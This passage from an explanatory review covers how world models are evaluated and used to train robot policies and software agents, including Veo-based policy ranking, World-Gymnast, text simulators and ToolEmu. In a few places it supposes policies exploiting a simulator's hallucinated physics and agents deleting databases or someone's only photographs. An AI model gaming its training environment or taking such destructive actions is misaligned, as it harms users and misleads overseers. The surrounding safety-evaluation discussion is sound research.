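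A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 20 of 1,000 manoeuvres would end in a collision. A model that recognises 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 30 safe manoeuvres is right 96.2% of the time, while one that calls every manoeuvre safe is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 collisions. Evaluations should therefore count misses and false alarms separately. Misses also do disproportionate harm, because a policy trained in the model will tend to exploit them.

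High image quality does not show that results obtained inside a world model will hold outside it. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues point out that standard video measures usually compare a prediction with the one future that actually followed. A model can therefore score well even if its predictions ignore the action. To find this fault, a tester has to run different actions from the same starting state and compare the predicted differences with a trusted reference.

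A small one-step error is also weak evidence that a result will hold outside the model. In the earlier braking example, small errors at each step turned a real crash into a predicted safe stop. The survey cites research on "objective mismatch", which found that accurate one-step predictions do not always lead to good control. Wang and colleagues suggest asking whether an error is *decision-critical*, meaning that it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which of two plans ranks as safer. A half-metre error in the position of a distant tree will rarely matter, but the same error in a stopping distance can.

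Uncertainty estimates need the same scrutiny. If 99% of the test states are routine, a model can be badly overconfident about the other 1% and still look well calibrated on average.

### Four levels of evidence

The survey sorts results into four levels by how far they extend from the model towards real use. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | Example of a good result | What it leaves open |
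|---|---|---|
| Model | Predicted gaps between cars match the measured ones | Whether the remaining errors change a decision |
| Planning | The model prefers braking wherever a trusted simulator does | Whether the car brakes in time |
| Behaviour | The car completes 100 test trips without a collision | Whether it stays safe in other conditions |
| Operational | A monitor detects a fault and a backup controller takes over in time, even after a software update | Whether it detects other faults |

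A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. The 100 trips without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%, and a car that never moved would also pass this test. The research-van tests provided evidence only about planning, because neither model controlled the van, while the tests on legged robots and FOSP's arm provided evidence about behaviour.

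For the planning level, Wang and colleagues recommend a *paired-candidate* test. It starts from one state and evaluates the same set of possible plans twice, first in the world model and then in an independent simulator or a controlled physical test. The cost of a wrong choice is the regret

$$\text{regret} = U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau)$$

where U_ref is a plan's value in the reference, τ* is the best plan that satisfies the constraints there, and τ̂ is the plan that the world model selects. If braking is worth 8 in the reference and driving on is worth 3, a model that selects driving on has a regret of 5. The test should also report how often the model calls an unsafe plan safe, and how often it does the reverse.

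The paired test has limits too. Ranking the plans perfectly doesn't help if all of them are dangerous, and a reference simulator may omit the same hazard as the world model. The survey recommends the protocol but found no single version of it in established use.

Its main finding is that the links between the levels are missing. Studies of models often report accuracy or return without showing which prediction changed a plan. Tests of behaviour count collisions without recording what the model predicted beforehand. It may therefore be impossible to tell whether the predicted motion, the cost function or the brakes caused a crash. Benchmarks also define collisions and near misses differently. Most datasets contain only the action somebody took, so they can't be used to check long predictions about the alternatives.

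Retraining a world model can change its predictions, uncertainty and ranking of plans all at once, which may invalidate a safety threshold set for the old version. Few studies follow a system through several updates. None of the resources that Wang and colleagues examined measured all five of internal-state accuracy, the ranking of alternative actions, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from a bad update. They cite 163 works but do not claim to cover the whole field.

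### Ranking robot policies in a video simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares simulated manipulation trials with more than 1,600 real ones on a two-armed robot. The simulator is Veo 2, a video generator, with further training on robot recordings. It generates what four cameras would see, given the current camera images and the robot's next planned poses.

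The policies are *vision-language-action* policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team tested eight versions on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly with them.

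One of the team's measures counts only ranking mistakes. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order, and it averages these differences. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real trials, while the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator swaps the last two, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the three values are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average is 0.067. This low average is a good score, even though every prediction is 15 to 30 points too low. Those errors are harmless when choosing between policies, but they matter when deciding whether the best one is reliable enough to use.

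The team also tested unfamiliar scenes, using an image editor to change the background, add soft toys as distractions or introduce a new object for the robot to handle, and then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and a new object most. The ranking score was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but these figures cover only a handful of conditions. All the policies did badly with new objects, which made them harder to tell apart. The videos also showed why the strongest policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar object, a banana.

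For the safety tests, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. It focused on cases where the danger depends on how the policy acts, and left out requests that a filter could reject in advance, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device. In one scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

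These examples of correct warnings do not show how often the simulator raises false alarms, and the team does not report that rate. Measuring how often the simulator misses unsafe behaviour would require a different experiment, in which the real robot also acts out scenes where the simulator predicted safe behaviour.

The simulator's known faults could cause both kinds of error. It handles contact with small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was moving something else. It also cannot show a danger that develops after the eight seconds end. The laptop test avoided some of these difficulties because the video only had to show the robot closing the lid on the scissors, and a person could infer that the screen would break.

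The policies had not been trained in this simulator, so they could not have learned its weaknesses. Its ranking could be less accurate for policies that were trained in it.

### Robots trained inside a video model

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy inside a video model and then tested it on real robots. The policy had first learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. In the video model, it starts from a single image and an instruction and acts for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

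The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares them with each other:

$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_k is the reward for attempt k, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. A positive value makes the actions in that attempt more likely. If two attempts succeed, each success has a value of 1.62 and each failure has a value of −0.54. If all eight fail, the rewards are all the same and training discards the group, so the starting policy has to succeed occasionally.

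The formula also amplifies the effect of false successes. If the video model wrongly shows a success in a group where every attempt should have failed, that attempt gets a value of 2.47 and affects training more than either of the two successes above. The same would happen if GPT-4o mistakenly judged one of those failures to be a success.

The table gives percentage success rates on the real robot, with standard errors. "Filtered imitation" uses the same video model but imitates only recorded demonstrations and the imagined attempts judged successful. SIMPLER is a hand-built simulator of the same robot.

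| Task | Starting policy | Filtered imitation | Trained in SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 34 ± 7 | 58 ± 4 |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6 | 60 ± 8 | 74 ± 5 | 62 ± 6 |
| Eggplant into blue sink | 4 ± 4 | 10 ± 3 | 32 ± 10 | 72 ± 10 |
| Eggplant into yellow basket | 8 ± 4 | 17 ± 17 | 40 ± 10 | 78 ± 2 |

Sharma and colleagues highlight an 18-fold improvement on the blue-sink task, but the multiple is large because the starting policy almost never succeeded. Average success across the four tasks rose from 28.5% to 67.5%. This is good evidence that learning from a video model can improve a policy's performance on a real robot.

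Filtered imitation averaged 29%, although it used as many imagined steps. The benefit therefore depends on both the video model and how the policy learns from the imagined attempts. Imitation may have done worse because it overfits to hallucinations and to failures wrongly judged as successes.

The comparison with SIMPLER is less clear. World-Gymnast's higher average is impressive because SIMPLER included copies of the four test scenes, while World-Gymnast did not train on these tasks. However, SIMPLER did better at closing the drawer. The rewards also differed, because the starting policy succeeded so rarely in SIMPLER that Sharma and colleagues had to reward partial progress there. This may partly explain SIMPLER's weaker results.

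Some of the other results come from tests inside the video model, where training with added distractions, new instructions or more tasks raised success from 74% to between 78% and 81%. The same model supplied both the training and the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit it could also score well.

Two further experiments tested policies on the real robot. In the first, extra training from only the opening image and instruction of each test task raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but the policy generally became worse at other tasks. In the second, the video model was updated with about 100 real trajectories per task, and a policy trained in the updated model closed the drawer in 95% of trials.

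*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds that video models follow actions imprecisely, particularly in failures that come close to success. For example, if a gripper closes just beside an object, the model might show it picking the object up. The method trains its video model to predict success along with the images, and updates it with attempts by each improved policy. After two rounds, real-world success had risen by 36.7% on one task and 26.6% on another.

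*VLAW* (2026) also alternates between improving the policy and improving the world model, and reports consistent gains on tasks that involve a lot of contact. Its world model is accurate on the tasks it received new data for, but the evaluation covers only five task categories. *WMPO* (2025) optimises the policy entirely inside a video model. It reports that its policies outperform methods without a world model, in simulation and on real robots, and that they learned to correct their own mistakes.

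Methods that keep collecting data on the real robot provide weaker evidence for strictly offline learning. The gains are also in task performance rather than safety. World-Gymnast counts a robot as successful if it puts the eggplant in the basket, even if it knocks something over on the way. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit hallucinated physics and need rigorous safety checks before safety-critical use.

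### A language model in place of a website or tool

A software agent that manages files or shops online sends commands and reads replies. If both are text, a language model can simulate the environment by writing the replies. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a simulator a *text world model* and surveys how researchers build and use these models.

If an agent sends a command to delete a customer database, a real server would carry it out. A language model that simulates the server would only write a plausible reply, such as a message that 3,412 records are gone, without deleting anything. If the agent then asks for a customer's order, the simulated server should reply that the order does not exist.

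To do this, the language model needs the conversation so far, a description of each tool, an example trajectory and the format of the replies, according to *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025). It does not need access to the real system. But unless something else stores the simulated database, its contents exist only in the text. If the language model's later replies don't reflect the deletion, they may include the customer again, and the agent will see no sign of the damage.

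A language model can also write a program that acts as the environment. One method in the survey gives each simulated environment a small database, so a deletion removes a record from the simulation and later replies reflect the change. This approach works only where code can express the environment's rules.

Language models trained on recorded interactions predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time in some structured text games, but they do much worse on a shopping website. A predicted shopping page may also be almost identical to the real one but lack the product the agent is looking for. A method called BehR therefore checks whether a fixed agent would be as likely to take the recorded next action after the predicted page as after the real one, which is close to the test for decision-critical errors.

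Danger is harder to simulate when the harm appears in a different part of the system from the action that caused it. Li and colleagues cite research on company software in which language models often failed to predict hidden side effects that spread through the system. For instance, closing a former employee's account might stop a payroll program that runs under it. The model would be correct to reply that the account is closed, but the agent cannot learn that the action did harm unless the model also predicts the missed payments.

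### Training software agents on simulated replies

Simia-SFT uses a language model to simulate the user, the agent and the tools. It generated more than 90,000 transitions from a small set of example trajectories, without access to a real environment, and agents learn by imitating them. A companion method, Simia-RL, uses the language model as both environment and judge while the agent learns by trial and error. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained in the real environment. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulated replies were more consistent and easier to explore. That may help an agent learn routine work, but if the simulator lacks the faults of real software, the agent gets no practice in handling them.

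*From Word to World* (2025), also known as Word2World, trained language models to simulate five text environments. Agents that imitated 1,000 trajectories generated by these simulators did as well as agents that imitated 1,000 real ones. The simulators themselves learned from 40,000 to 70,000 recorded trajectories per environment, so the method still needs a lot of real data. More data stopped helping after about 20,000 trajectories in structured environments, but the simulator for a tool-use environment was still improving at 160,000.

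Word2World also measures what share of the trajectories that succeed in the simulator also succeed in the real environment. If 80 out of 100 do, this *consistency ratio* is 0.8. It remains high in structured environments but drops in open-ended ones unless the simulator's predictions are anchored to something real. The ratio detects false successes, but not actions that fail in the simulator and would have worked in reality. It also does not measure harm. A safety version would measure what share of the trajectories that look harmless in the simulator are harmless in reality.

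Simulated people can also be misleading. One study in the survey compared 31 language models, each playing the user, with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. Many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving, which made the agents' job easier. In another study, agents succeeded much less often when a model trained on real conversations replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. An agent trained with forgiving users may learn little about what happens when it misunderstands an angry or impatient one.

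Text simulators are also subject to distribution shift. As an agent explores, their outputs differ more and more from what a real system would return. Environments backed by a database or code are more stable, but Li and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for simulators that generate free text.

### From simulated accidents to safer agents

Simulated tools were an early way to look for accidents without causing real ones. In ToolEmu, introduced by Ruan and colleagues in 2023, a language model simulates tools such as a bank account or a computer terminal, and a language-model evaluator judges whether the agent has caused harm. An adversarial version sets up situations where a careless agent is likely to go wrong. Across 144 test cases, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time according to the evaluator. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could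 happen in reality, so nearly a third were false alarms. The 68.8% figure does not measure how many real dangers the simulation missed.

In later work, the fine-tuned text world models from Word2World predict the result of each action before an agent takes it, and the agent proceeds only if the prediction indicates success. Li and colleagues report that this check improved success on web tasks and prevented catastrophic actions. However, a successful action can still be unsafe, as it would be if an agent asked to free up disk space deleted the only copy of someone's photographs. The check also fails if the world model overlooks a side effect or the agent doesn't consult it. The survey mentions agents that consulted an available world model in fewer than 1% of episodes.

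Work that trains agents on simulated failures has mostly dealt with failures to complete a task. WebSynthesis trains agents on trajectories from a simulated web, including successful ones and ones in which the agent recovers from a mistake. Steve-Evolving, a Minecraft agent, turns its failures into written rules that block similar actions later, but those failures come from playing the game, not from a learned simulator. CLI-Gym creates tasks for agents by damaging a working computer system in an isolated software container. The destructive commands set up the task and are not examples of the agent's own misconduct.

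The survey reports the benefits of training on simulated experience mainly as tasks completed, so it offers little evidence that training on unsafe imagined trajectories makes software agents safer. To test this directly, researchers could train two agents on the same tasks, include simulated accidents for only one, and count the harmful commands each issues in a real but isolated system. In a container like those in CLI-Gym, both agents could delete real files without anyone losing data.
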